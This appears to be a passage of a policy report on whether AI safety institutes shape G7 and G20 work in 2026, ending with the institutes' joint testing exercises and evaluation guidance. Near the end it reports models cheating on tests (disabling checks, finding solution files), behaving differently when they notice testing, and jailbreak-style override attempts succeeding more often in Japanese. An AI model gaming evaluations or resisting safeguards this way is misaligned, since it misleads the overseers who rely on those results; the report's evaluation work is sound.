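The reporting framework is the part of the Hiroshima process that regularly produces new information. Companies voluntarily describe how they handle governance, security and risk, and the OECD publishes their answers. In April 2025, 19 organisations published the first reports, according to the journalist 春夏冬 in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026). By the end of the first year, 25 companies had taken part, which Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* calls modest for a project backed by the main G7 economies.

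The OECD then simplified the questionnaire and used more closed questions, where a company chooses from set answers. Some questions now depend on whether a company develops models, builds applications or only uses AI. According to Alliancy, a senior OECD official said the changes were meant to encourage smaller firms with fewer resources to take part. In October 2026 the OECD published answers from 31 organisations under the revised framework.

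This increase may not help anyone who studies advanced models. The revision was designed to encourage small firms that use AI but do not develop it to take part, and some of the newcomers may be such firms. 春夏冬 also notes that seven Japanese companies took part in both rounds, so the growth came from elsewhere.

An institute could use the reports to decide what to test. Suppose five developers all answer that they check their models for biological risks before release. One might ask its model a few hundred exam questions, while another might hire biologists to work with its model for a month. An institute with access to all five models could run the same test on each and see how much the five answers have in common. It could then help the OECD write better questions or the reading guide that ministers wanted in Montréal.

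Closed questions make this kind of comparison easier, but they can leave out the details an evaluator most needs, such as how long the testers had and what tools they used. The companies also write the reports themselves. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), written for the think tanks that advise the G7, proposes adding common risk indicators and peer review. Institutes would be natural reviewers, but a company that expects an institute to check its answers might become more careful or might stop reporting, since participation is voluntary.

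Institutes do not seem to have used the reports in this way yet, at least in public. The OECD has started to study the reports itself. *Inside AI risk management* is the first in a planned series on OECD.AI about the answers to the revised questionnaire.

### What ministers promised in Paris

The Network finally appeared in a G7 text on 29 May 2026, when digital ministers promised in the G7 (2026) declaration from Paris to "initiate discussions" that would include members of the Network and the OECD. The aim was to improve "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks" and to promote innovation and AI adoption.

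A risk assessment framework is a method for deciding how dangerous an AI system is. One developer might rate a model's cyber risk as high if the model helps a skilled hacker work faster, and another only if the model can carry out an attack alone. Both could test the same model honestly and give it different ratings. If the frameworks were comparable, an official could tell how a rating under one corresponds to a rating under the other. This would not require developers to adopt the same framework or governments to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

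This is a sensible job for institutes, and it avoids most of the disputes over values that standards bodies face. But ministers committed to very little. They did not say whether they meant company frameworks, government frameworks or both, and they did not ask for a report, a method or a test. They invited "members" of the Network, so France could have consulted two or three institutes without asking the Network to agree on anything. The discussions were to begin under France's presidency, which ends in December.

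The vague wording probably made the sentence easier to agree on. The US accepted the declaration three months after NIST said that CAISI would use the Network to advocate for American interests. Talks meant to drive AI adoption would have been easy for the US to support.

Ministers did not connect the Network with other technical work in the same declaration. They welcomed the continued work of a G7 contact group on digital standards without mentioning the institutes. They also planned more talks between national experts on detecting AI-generated content, a topic that both the Network and the short-lived transatlantic Dialogue had discussed. France offered its "Meta-detector", a free tool that runs several detection programs and compares their results. Institute staff might be among the experts, but ministers let each government choose its own.

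### Évian gives the work to finance officials

The G7 leaders met in Évian less than three weeks later. One paragraph of their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks and opportunities with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. They also asked the G7 cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. They did not name an institute or refer to the discussions promised in Paris. Kenya and South Korea, which belong to the Network but not to the G7, also supported the statement.

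The cyber expert group's members come from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, not from bodies that test AI models. The group had already worked on AI. In October 2025 HM Treasury (2025) published a statement in which the group encouraged governments to monitor the technology and deal with the cyber risks it might create. Leaders therefore gave the work to an existing group with a place in the G7's finance meetings, whereas the institutes had no G7 group of their own and no place in those meetings.

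Within four months, in October, finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to hold exercises in responding to simulated cyber-attacks that use frontier AI, according to The News' *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning*. Finance ministries and central banks will write the scenarios, and private banks may take part in some of them. The institutes could help, because a realistic scenario depends on which parts of an attack current models can carry out. The News does not mention any plan to consult them.

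Company executives made more ambitious proposals at a working lunch on the last day. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. The lunch produced nothing binding, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to American models.

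Bitter writes that leaders at the summit unanimously agreed to share data and to have "impartial evaluations and common standards" in methods for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems. He does not say which document he is quoting, and the quoted words appear in neither the growth statement nor the Paris declaration. If leaders did agree to this, it would be the strongest G7 commitment so far on the kind of work institutes do.

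Leaders adopted other texts at Évian, so the quotation may well be genuine. The phrase "algorithmic systems" might point to a text about online platforms or children's safety, since France also wanted scientists to evaluate the digital services that children use, but this is only a guess. The wording also resembles Altman's request at the lunch, and Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* treats common standards as an offer from AI executives that leaders had yet to accept. It calls for enforceable standards that governments and civil society help write. Until someone identifies the document, the pledge is weak evidence that leaders gave institutes anything to do.

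### Did the Mythos tests shape the summit?

UK AISI tested the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026. If an institute's findings have ever changed a G7 text, this is a likely case. The model worried governments more than any other, and G7 leaders took up the subject of the tests a few weeks later. In the growth statement, leaders gave the "rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models as the reason for their request to finance ministers.

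Kirton, writing the day before the lunch, supports part of this story. He argues that no G7 leader was an expert on AI and that all of them were shocked when Anthropic released Mythos, because it exposed weaknesses in the computer systems of their governments, armed forces and companies. Such leaders would need technical advice, as Variengien and Martinet assumed. But Kirton attributes the shock to the model's release, does not mention UK AISI's tests, and gives no source for what the leaders felt.

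Leaders had other reasons to act. Kirton calls the US order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to shut down two newer models, a second shock. The order probably explains the talks about access to American models better than it explains the growth statement, which officials would have been negotiating for some time. Finance officials had also noticed AI before UK AISI first tested Mythos Preview, since the cyber expert group had published its statement on AI six months earlier.

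UK AISI's findings could still plausibly have reached the text. The Treasury and the Bank of England, or the British sherpa, could have read them and raised them with their counterparts in other countries. No public record seems to show that either happened. The leaders did not cite the tests or use any measurement or definition that clearly came from them.

The public evidence shows only that the tests came before the statement. British briefing papers or earlier drafts of it could show more. Even if UK AISI helped put the danger on the agenda by persuading leaders that it was real, the leaders asked others, not the institute, to deal with it.

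### After Paris

Digital ministers met again online on 20 October to discuss AI security. Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* (2026) reported that they agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, which is close to what they had promised to discuss in Paris. However, the meeting produced only a chair's statement, France's description of the discussion, which the other governments did not have to approve as their own position.

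春夏冬 describes the statement in detail, using the Japanese government's provisional translation. France wrote that members should take a coordinated approach to understanding and sharing information about risks and incidents. It also recommended drawing on existing work, and listed the Network alongside ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC, ETSI (a European standards body for telecommunications), the OECD's working party on AI governance and the Hiroshima reporting framework. The list is useful recognition for the institutes because it places them among the bodies that governments would normally turn to for technical work, but France did not give the Network any tasks.

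It is therefore only partly true that the Paris discussions began. Ministers did discuss risk assessment with the OECD present, and most of their governments have institutes in the Network. But there seems to be no public record of institute staff meeting to compare risk assessment frameworks, and no comparison has appeared. Officials may have held such talks privately, but these had not led to a published method by November.

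France had wanted much more from the G7, including a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for digital affairs, told the French Senate that she had held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to get support for the group. The US was not ready to join a statement with the other six countries and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which relays a report by Politico Europe.

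Le Hénanff had an obvious reason to blame Washington for the failure of her proposal, but an anonymous American official more or less confirmed her account. The official called the French plan vaguely defined and said the administration was worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates American work on AI.

The complaint about vagueness has some basis, because a government asked to support "a high-level group" could reasonably have wondered what the group would do. Le Hénanff described a group that would test models, whereas the one in the chair's statement would mainly coordinate the G7's existing channels, for example during a fast-moving AI emergency. Testing would have needed institute staff, secure computers and agreements with developers, while coordination could have been a regular call between senior officials.

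Coordination is a real problem, though. France listed four existing G7 channels that deal with the security of frontier AI:

- the digital and technology working group
- a working group of national cybersecurity agencies
- the cyber expert group of financial authorities
- the Ise-Shima group on cyber issues, which works alongside foreign ministries

None of these four belongs to the institutes. If UK AISI or its Japanese counterpart found something urgent in a new model, it would have to persuade another part of its government to raise the finding in one of them, and officials in the other three might not hear about it for some time. A high-level group could have fixed this even without testing models itself.

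The American refusal also counts against Kirton's expectation in June that the interests of the US government and its companies were converging on a common or coordinated approach to regulation. By autumn the US government had become more worried about frontier AI, but it responded with its own accord and task force. Other members kept looking for a shared solution. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an organisation for AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

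France then turned to other partners. Le Hénanff said it would keep pursuing the idea in Europe with the help of INESIA, the French institute for evaluating AI, and Inria, a public research institute for digital technology. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together governments and companies for an appeal that is not a G7 text. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, supported independent evaluations that cover malicious use and loss of control, Libnanews reported. Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French presidency announced no timetable and no penalties for companies that fail to keep their commitments.

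France planned to raise its G7 proposal again in December. The US takes over the presidency in 2027, so the Paris discussions will probably continue only if the US government wants them to. It accepted the Paris declaration, which suggests that it is willing to tolerate an exchange between experts. A standing group for joint model testing looks much less likely while the US government regards even the French proposal as bureaucracy.

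## The record in the G20

The G20 discussed AI before any AI safety institute existed. Its work on the digital economy began under China's presidency in 2016 (G20, 2019). Under Japan's presidency in 2019, ministers agreed on AI principles based on those of the OECD. India hosted the leaders' summit in September 2023, two months before the British and American governments announced their institutes, so none of these presidencies could have given an institute a role.

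Brazil in 2024 and South Africa in 2025 had the first chance to involve AI safety institutes in the G20's work. Under Brazil, the G20's digital ministers made AI one of their four subjects, but the G20 (2024) declaration links it to "inclusive sustainable development and inequalities reduction". Under South Africa, the research ministers committed to the responsible and ethical use of science and technology in the G20 (2025) declaration. Neither presidency is known to have asked an institute for anything, although a small request to a working group could easily have gone unnoticed.

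### What ministers agreed in Chapel Hill

The United States chaired the G20 in 2026 and held a two-day Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, that ended on 2 September. The Commerce Department and the White House science office hosted it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Because CAISI, the US institute, is part of the Commerce Department, the ministerial's statement was the G20 text most likely to mention an institute.

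Ministers agreed on two documents, and neither mentions an institute or the Network. The first is a six-part statement on innovation policy, public services, skills, intellectual property, standards and supply chains. The second, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), contains 24 short recommendations covering a technology's development from research through testing to widespread use. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the principles, although newspapers described them as guidelines for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said they could be applied to any new technology "within any legal system". He gave the delivery drone as his example of a technology that needed new rules, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

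The statement's section on standards is titled "AI for Standards and Standards for AI", and most of it is about using AI for standards. Ministers hope that AI can compare different countries' technical rules and reduce duplicate testing. For example, a company that sells the same medical scanner in two markets may currently have to test it twice, and an AI system might show where the two sets of requirements already match.

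They wrote much less about standards for AI itself. They said that standards and regulations should not create unnecessary obstacles to trade, and that competition "alongside standards" can help make models secure and trustworthy. In the G20 statement they also said that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumer choice is a sensible way to judge price and quality. It works badly for the dangers that institutes study, because a customer can tell whether a chatbot writes a good letter but not whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen, and would probably not be the victim.

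Ministers used one phrase that does describe what institutes do when they encouraged all members to "advance measurement science for AI". NIST had used the same term in February, when it explained what CAISI would promote in the Network. Someone from NIST may therefore have suggested the wording, which would make it the clearest sign of an institute's influence on a G20 text. But Commerce officials could just as easily have used their own department's vocabulary. Ministers also set no test, responsible body or date for this work.

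### Where the press reports differ from the text

Most people will know the Carolina Principles from news reports. Bloomberg's account, published by Business Standard, and a similar one from Infocom overstate what ministers signed.

| Advice in the news reports | What ministers wrote |
|---|---|
| Regulate AI sector by sector | Apply existing sector rules "where appropriate", and use new rules only to fill gaps |
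| Avoid creating new regulatory bodies | No such advice, but members should develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" |
| Work more closely with industry to vet new technologies | No direct call for joint vetting, but governments should support real-world testing and use the results when they write rules |

Stan reported that American officials had planned to press for the advice against new bodies, so it probably came from them. The US may have asked for such a sentence and other governments refused, or officials may have described the principles to reporters as they wished to see them. Either way, a G20 member can set up an AI regulator without breaking a G20 commitment. Even the stronger version would not have affected most institutes, since they are not regulators.

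The supposed call for joint vetting matters more here, because vetting new models with their developers is most of what an institute does. The nearest passages in the principles are about regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator relaxes some rules so that a company can try a product under supervision, and other kinds of real-world testing. Ministers wanted these tests to show whether a technology is feasible and performs well. A drone company, for example, might use a sandbox to find out whether its drones deliver to the right address. An institute instead looks for dangers, such as whether a model could help someone attack the power grid, and a bad result might delay a product's release, which a sandbox is meant to speed up.

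Still, governments that want to use institutes have room to do so. Ministers said governments should use test data when they write or revise regulations, and should update rules that no longer fit what a technology can do. An institute's findings are evidence of this kind. Ministers also favoured performance-based standards, which set a result and let companies choose how to reach it. For instance, a standard might require a model to refuse nearly all requests for help with a weapon. Someone, perhaps an institute, would have to write the test requests and decide what counts as a refusal. The last of the 24 recommendations supports voluntary international cooperation and sharing of best practice, which is roughly what the Network does.

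A government that sees no need for an institute can read the same passages and change nothing. It can also cite the recommendation to consider the "opportunity cost" of adopting a technology late or not at all. An institute would have to address that cost whenever it advised waiting.

### Why everyone could sign

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said that all 20 countries had agreed and that reaching agreement had taken "an enormous amount of work". China and Russia were among them, which is unusual for an American text on technology. Lutnick was pleased that no country had stayed outside the consensus just to make a point.

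The text was fairly easy to sign, and China gave up nothing by doing so. It is not binding, members may apply it flexibly, and the phrase "where appropriate" appears four times in four pages. The sentence on national sovereignty suits an American government that rejects global governance of AI, as well as any government that does not want foreigners commenting on its rules.

China's endorsement is therefore poor evidence that it would accept a common test of dangerous capabilities. In the same week, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster called the models of leading American companies "distorted" and accused the US of using safety limits to control the technology, according to Business Standard. The account singled out Anthropic for refusing China access to its most powerful models. If Chinese officials share that opinion, they will be suspicious of safety findings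 from an American or British institute, even if the science is good.

The European Commission endorsed the principles but wanted closer coordination between governments. Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, told Bloomberg after the meeting that recent attacks by rogue AI models showed the need for it. She said "We think that we should work together" on preparing for such risks, and added that agreement was hard among so many countries.

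Some company heads had similar concerns. Infocom reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, raised the need for international standards and oversight, particularly because of cybersecurity risks. But Bloomberg listed Altman among the executives who supported the administration's hands-off approach. He may well have done both, since a company can want fewer domestic rules and also want governments to agree on how to test models. Unlike Hassabis, Jensen Huang of Nvidia urged governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm, and said companies should be responsible for developing AI safely.

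None of these reservations led to any work on safety. The follow-up projects that ministers named, the AI Prosperity Objectives and the AI Prosperity Compact, are about training workers.

### The leaders have not met yet

Ministers sent the Carolina Principles to the leaders for formal adoption. As of 4 December 2026 the leaders had not yet adopted them, since President Trump is due to host the summit in the Miami area on 14 December, according to the Greek site MyPortal. Trump said on 4 December that he did not expect Vladimir Putin to come, but that Russia and China would be represented in some way.

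AI may not get much space in the leaders' declaration. Two delegates, speaking anonymously in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026), said the US wanted to narrow the agenda to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". That was at the end of June, before the Chapel Hill meeting and the autumn's alarm about AI, so the list may have changed. The US also left the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank off the guest list, MyPortal reported. If the US is leaving out the G20's usual economic advisers, it seems unlikely to bring in new technical ones.

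### Burnham's plan for 2027

The United Kingdom takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit, and Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. He announced this in September, around the time of his first speech to the UN General Assembly. He told reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its ties with the EU, the US and China and its expertise, including that of UK AISI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

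He gave details to a committee of MPs on 30 November. Countries would negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during 2027 and agree on it at the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards:

- people stay in control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong
- developers are open about risks and report incidents
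- independent experts can assess how well companies manage those risks
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine

Burnham quoted a letter from UK AISI to explain why he thought an agreement was urgent. The institute's experts believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

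This is the clearest public case so far of an institute informing its government's position in one of the three forums. In the G7, one can say only that UK AISI's tests of Mythos came before a leaders' statement. In the G20, a head of government named the institute, quoted its assessment and used it to support a proposal. But he had announced the plan two months before he quoted the letter, and in September he said that warnings from people who knew about AI had made him reconsider. The institute may have been among those people. It is safer to conclude that the letter strengthened the case for the plan than that it led to it.

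The institute's second job is to propose international technical standards for other governments to discuss. It is expected to publish them before the Miami summit, IBTimes UK reported. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reported that Britain wants to offer the institute's expertise to other countries so that they can evaluate advanced models independently of the companies that make them. According to a summary of a Politico report on the Greek site Enikos, Britain's first task in the G20 will be to win agreement on technical standards.

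If the document appears, an institute will have drafted material for the G20 to negotiate over. Neither the TTC nor the G7 is known to have asked an institute to do this. The document will become a formal standard only if a body such as ISO adopts it. Delegations would have only days to read it before the Miami summit, so serious discussion would have to wait for the British presidency.

Britain has a weakness in these talks. The government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It would be asking other countries to require developers to report incidents and accept independent assessment while UK AISI still relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. The government could reply that a national law would do little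 about models built elsewhere, and that waiting lets it fit the law to whatever the G20 agrees. Both points are reasonable, but a sceptical negotiator from India or Brazil will probably still ask why Britain has not legislated first.

### Everyone, or only the willing

The G20's great advantage is that 12 of its 19 member countries, including China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, are outside the Network. An agreement between Network members alone would not cover the Chinese companies that build advanced models. It would also be hard to persuade a country to follow a testing method it had no part in designing.

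The least willing government sets the limit on what the G20 can agree, and so far members have agreed mainly on light regulation. It is uncertain whether that will hold in 2027. The Carolina Principles come from one meeting, whose host wanted light regulation and wrote the agenda. Britain, the next chair, will ask for something different. But the United States will still have a veto, and in the autumn it turned down even France's proposal for a G7 group on advanced AI.

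In a speech to the UN reported by ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), Burnham took as his model the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles that each country then put into practice. At their London summit in 2009, G20 leaders also set up the Financial Stability Board, a technical body that still reports to the G20. This precedent is encouraging for the institutes because it shows that the forum can create a permanent place for experts when its members choose to. But by then banks had already failed and every government was facing the cost, whereas governments still disagree about whether the worst dangers of AI are real. Trump has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax".

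American companies have accepted outside auditors under the September accord, and the US and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. These arrangements are voluntary or bilateral, but they deal with two of Burnham's four safeguards and give the G20 some common ground. The US and China might accept a G20 request that members recognise both practices, and institutes could then work out what an incident report or an outside assessment should contain.

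Burnham's government also talks about a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Enikos describes the aim as uniting rich countries around common standards. A coalition could agree on much more precise tests, and Britain already coordinates a group that could write them. When Britain took on that role, Adam Beaumont, then UK AISI's interim director, said the institutes' approach to evaluation "has to be global too", according to DSIT, the British technology department. But a coalition of rich countries would closely resemble the Network, which Britain can convene without the G20 presidency. The presidency adds a year in which British officials can present UK AISI's methods to Chinese, Indian and Brazilian negotiators and find out which parts they would accept.

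## What the institutes have produced together, and how far it is from a standard

If the G7 or the G20 wanted a common test for advanced AI, the Network would be the obvious group to write it. Since 2024 its members have run three joint testing exercises, published a list of principles and completed one best practice document. Almost all of this work is about how to test models, rather than how dangerous any particular model is. Starting there was sensible, because a government is unlikely to trust a foreign test result that its own experts cannot reproduce.

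### Three joint tests

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October and November 2024 | The US, the UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and performance in 14 languages |
| Early 2025 | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia; the UK for hacking tasks | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking tasks |
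| Mid-2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia for hacking tasks | Several unnamed models | AI agents |

The 2024 pilot gives the clearest evidence of how far institutes' results can differ. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, against 94.8 for the UK and 96.4 for the US, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code, read one another's transcripts and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed both problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

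The institutes got different results on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, though not because of a bug or mistake. The model scored 82.7 in the US test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. American staff had asked the model to reason before it answered and had spent extra time improving their instructions, while the others kept theirs basic. The British and American scores show roughly how the model does with simple instructions and with a question carefully prepared by an expert, respectively.

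For the next exercise, members translated prompts into nine languages and used them to test two models' safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the language then checked them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1 and 73.7 per cent of the time on average. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and much weaker against some attempts to trick the models. Japan's institute found that 63.7 per cent of attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded in Japanese, compared with 26.3 per cent in English, a gap that testing only in English would have missed.

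Grading was also a problem. The AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The human reviewers did not always agree with each other, and some Korean reviewers changed their minds when they reread an answer. Canadian reviewers pointed out that asking for the text of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, meant as a copyright test, is not improper in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Shared software can fix a maths score but cannot resolve legal differences like this one.

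Members agreed on the prompts before the UK ran the hacking tasks in this exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling their results, as they had in the pilot.

In the third exercise, nine members, not including the US, tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser. Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, some were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction, and some were vague enough that a careless agent might leak a password. The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent, according to *International Joint Testing Exercise*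 (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

Those figures overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or using a tool incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The AI graders were also less reliable than in the earlier exercise, disagreeing with humans on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) later followed up on one weakness by testing whether agents expose sensitive data during ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them.

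UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia varied the settings on two sets of hacking tasks to see which affected the score. The choice of task set had the largest effect, while most of the settings made little difference. Neither changing the prompt nor removing a tool had a significant effect. In about 81 per cent of one model's failures on Cybench, the harder set, the model hit its limit on how much text it could process, but doubling the limit barely helped.

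This seems to contradict the pilot, where different prompts coincided with a gap of almost ten points. One possible reason is that American staff had tuned their pilot prompt to one benchmark, whereas the 2025 testers only added general advice on reasoning. Two models are also too few to draw a firm conclusion. The testers also found that results varied between attempts. On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model solved 39 on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 45. A tester who counts only the first attempt could therefore report a very different score from one who counts the best of ten.

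The members designed all three exercises to improve their methods, and they warned in 2025 against using the results to judge whether a model was fit for release. A British negotiator could cite the exercises to show that the institutes can work together, but not that a new model is dangerous.

### What members agreed after San Diego

When members renamed the Network in San Diego in December 2025, they also changed its mandate, towards rigorous and comparable ways of evaluating AI, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The following February, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points on which members agreed. Evaluators should:

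- decide what a test is for before they run it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- choose settings to suit the aim, which may be a model's best performance or its everyday one
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even on a small budget
- report each evaluation separately
- write headline findings that non-specialists can understand
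- state how uncertain the results are and make the tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

Few scientists would object to any of these, which is probably why ten members could agree on them. But several address problems that members had met in the joint tests. The point about headline findings is the most relevant to diplomacy, because a sherpa will not use a result they cannot follow. UK AISI says that evaluators should make their conclusions clear to policymakers.

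The five open questions were harder. By July 2026 individual members had written papers on three of them, which the AI Security Institute summarised. These are one institute's views, not positions the whole Network has adopted.

| Open question in February 2026 | Member's paper in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, not just models? | Singapore: build realistic test environments and combine rule-based, AI and human grading |
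| What should evaluators publish? | Canada: as much as possible, but not sensitive material such as data on chemical weapons or new ways around safeguards |
| What should come first when money and time are short? | France: work out which decision the test will inform and which results would change it |
| Should evaluations use "risk models"? | None listed |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |

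A risk model is a theory of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. Without one, a minister may learn that an AI model solved 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks but not know whether the power grid is in danger. An institute that wants to advise negotiators will often need a risk model, even if the Network never agrees that every test should have one.

### What the July 2026 document covers

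In July, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests in which software or another AI model marks the answers, and members wrote it for third-party evaluators who use existing tests.

Members left out several other kinds of evaluation:

- red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards
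- tests of AI agents
- assessments that need a specialist's judgement
- tests of propensities, meaning how a model is likely to behave
- studies of human uplift, which measure whether a model makes people better at a task than they would be with, say, an internet search

Much of UK AISI's early work falls under these headings. The guidance therefore covers the easiest part of the institutes' job and leaves out much of what worries governments. Members also excluded the interpretation of results, although they had made it a priority when they founded the Network. They defend the guidance's scope by saying that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests and that many of the practices also apply to agents. They plan to give agents particular attention in later guidance.

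An evaluator should state the purpose of a test, define exactly which ability it is meant to measure, and then justify the claim that it measures that ability. For example, a multiple-choice quiz on computer security would show whether a model knows the vocabulary, but not whether it could break into a computer system. Members warn that automation can make evaluators more likely to measure the wrong thing, because they may be tempted to measure whatever a machine can mark easily.

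Evaluators choosing a benchmark should read some of its questions and check that they are neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish between the models. They should also consider whether a developer may have trained its model on the questions, because a high score may then reflect only memorisation. A human score helps people judge whether a model's score of 10 per cent, for example, is good or bad. By these criteria, GSM8K was a poor choice for comparing leading models, but the institutes knew this and used it in the pilot only to practise working together.

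Members think evaluators who compare models should always mark answers in the same way. Evaluators may use different prompts, however, if they want to know the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model can hold another back. This partly settles the disagreement over SQuAD2.0, since the British and American approaches can both be right for different purposes.

Members use the term "capability elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. An evaluator tries different prompts and settings until the score reflects what the model can do, but must not tune on the questions used for the final test. Members suggest looking closely at two to five questions first, then using 70 to 80 per cent of the set for tuning and keeping 20 to 30 per cent unseen for the final test. This works well for large sets, but Cybench has only 40 tasks. Holding back a quarter of them would leave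 ten for the final test, and a single lucky success would raise the score by ten percentage points. Members call the percentages a rule of thumb and say that the number of questions usually matters more.

Evaluators should also record the settings that affect the score, including temperature (how random the model's answers are), how much reasoning the model does, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards are on. If an AI model marks the answers, evaluators should check a sample of its marks against human judgement, a sensible precaution given the problems with graders in the joint tests.

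Besides average scores, evaluators should keep full logs of what the model received and produced, along with the model version, the company that hosted it, the version of the test code and all settings. The institutes could not have found the cause of the GSM8K gap without these records. For more detail, members refer readers to a joint paper on log analysis by UK AISI and CAISI, so the two were still working together on technical questions in 2026.

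A surprising score may not reflect the model's ability. Models sometimes cheat by looking up answers online, disabling a check they fail or finding a solution file left in the test environment. They may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested, as some agents did in the third joint exercise. A model may notice the test without mentioning it. A hosting company can also serve a degraded copy of the model. Members advise evaluators to try a few questions first, compare the results with published scores and investigate any large difference.

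### What comes from NIST and what from Europe

The document relies heavily on *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). Members took comparability, realism and control of costs from it as their three principles for designing a test. They also refer readers to it for more detail on defining objectives, choosing benchmarks, adjusting settings and writing code. AI 800-2 is almost certainly the draft guide to benchmark tests that NIST mentioned in February.

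CAISI therefore seems to have succeeded in spreading American methods, but the advice on dividing up the questions comes from UK AISI, and several passages cite a testing guide from Singapore. Members cite the first public draft of AI 800-2, so NIST could still change the text they built on.

The EU's influence is less visible. In a footnote about validity, members cite its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Members note that the code requires evaluations to be sound, reproducible and applicable outside the test. Evaluators who follow the Network's advice would produce some of the evidence that they meet these requirements, but members do not claim that this would satisfy the code.

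### Why two institutes could still report 40 and 70 per cent

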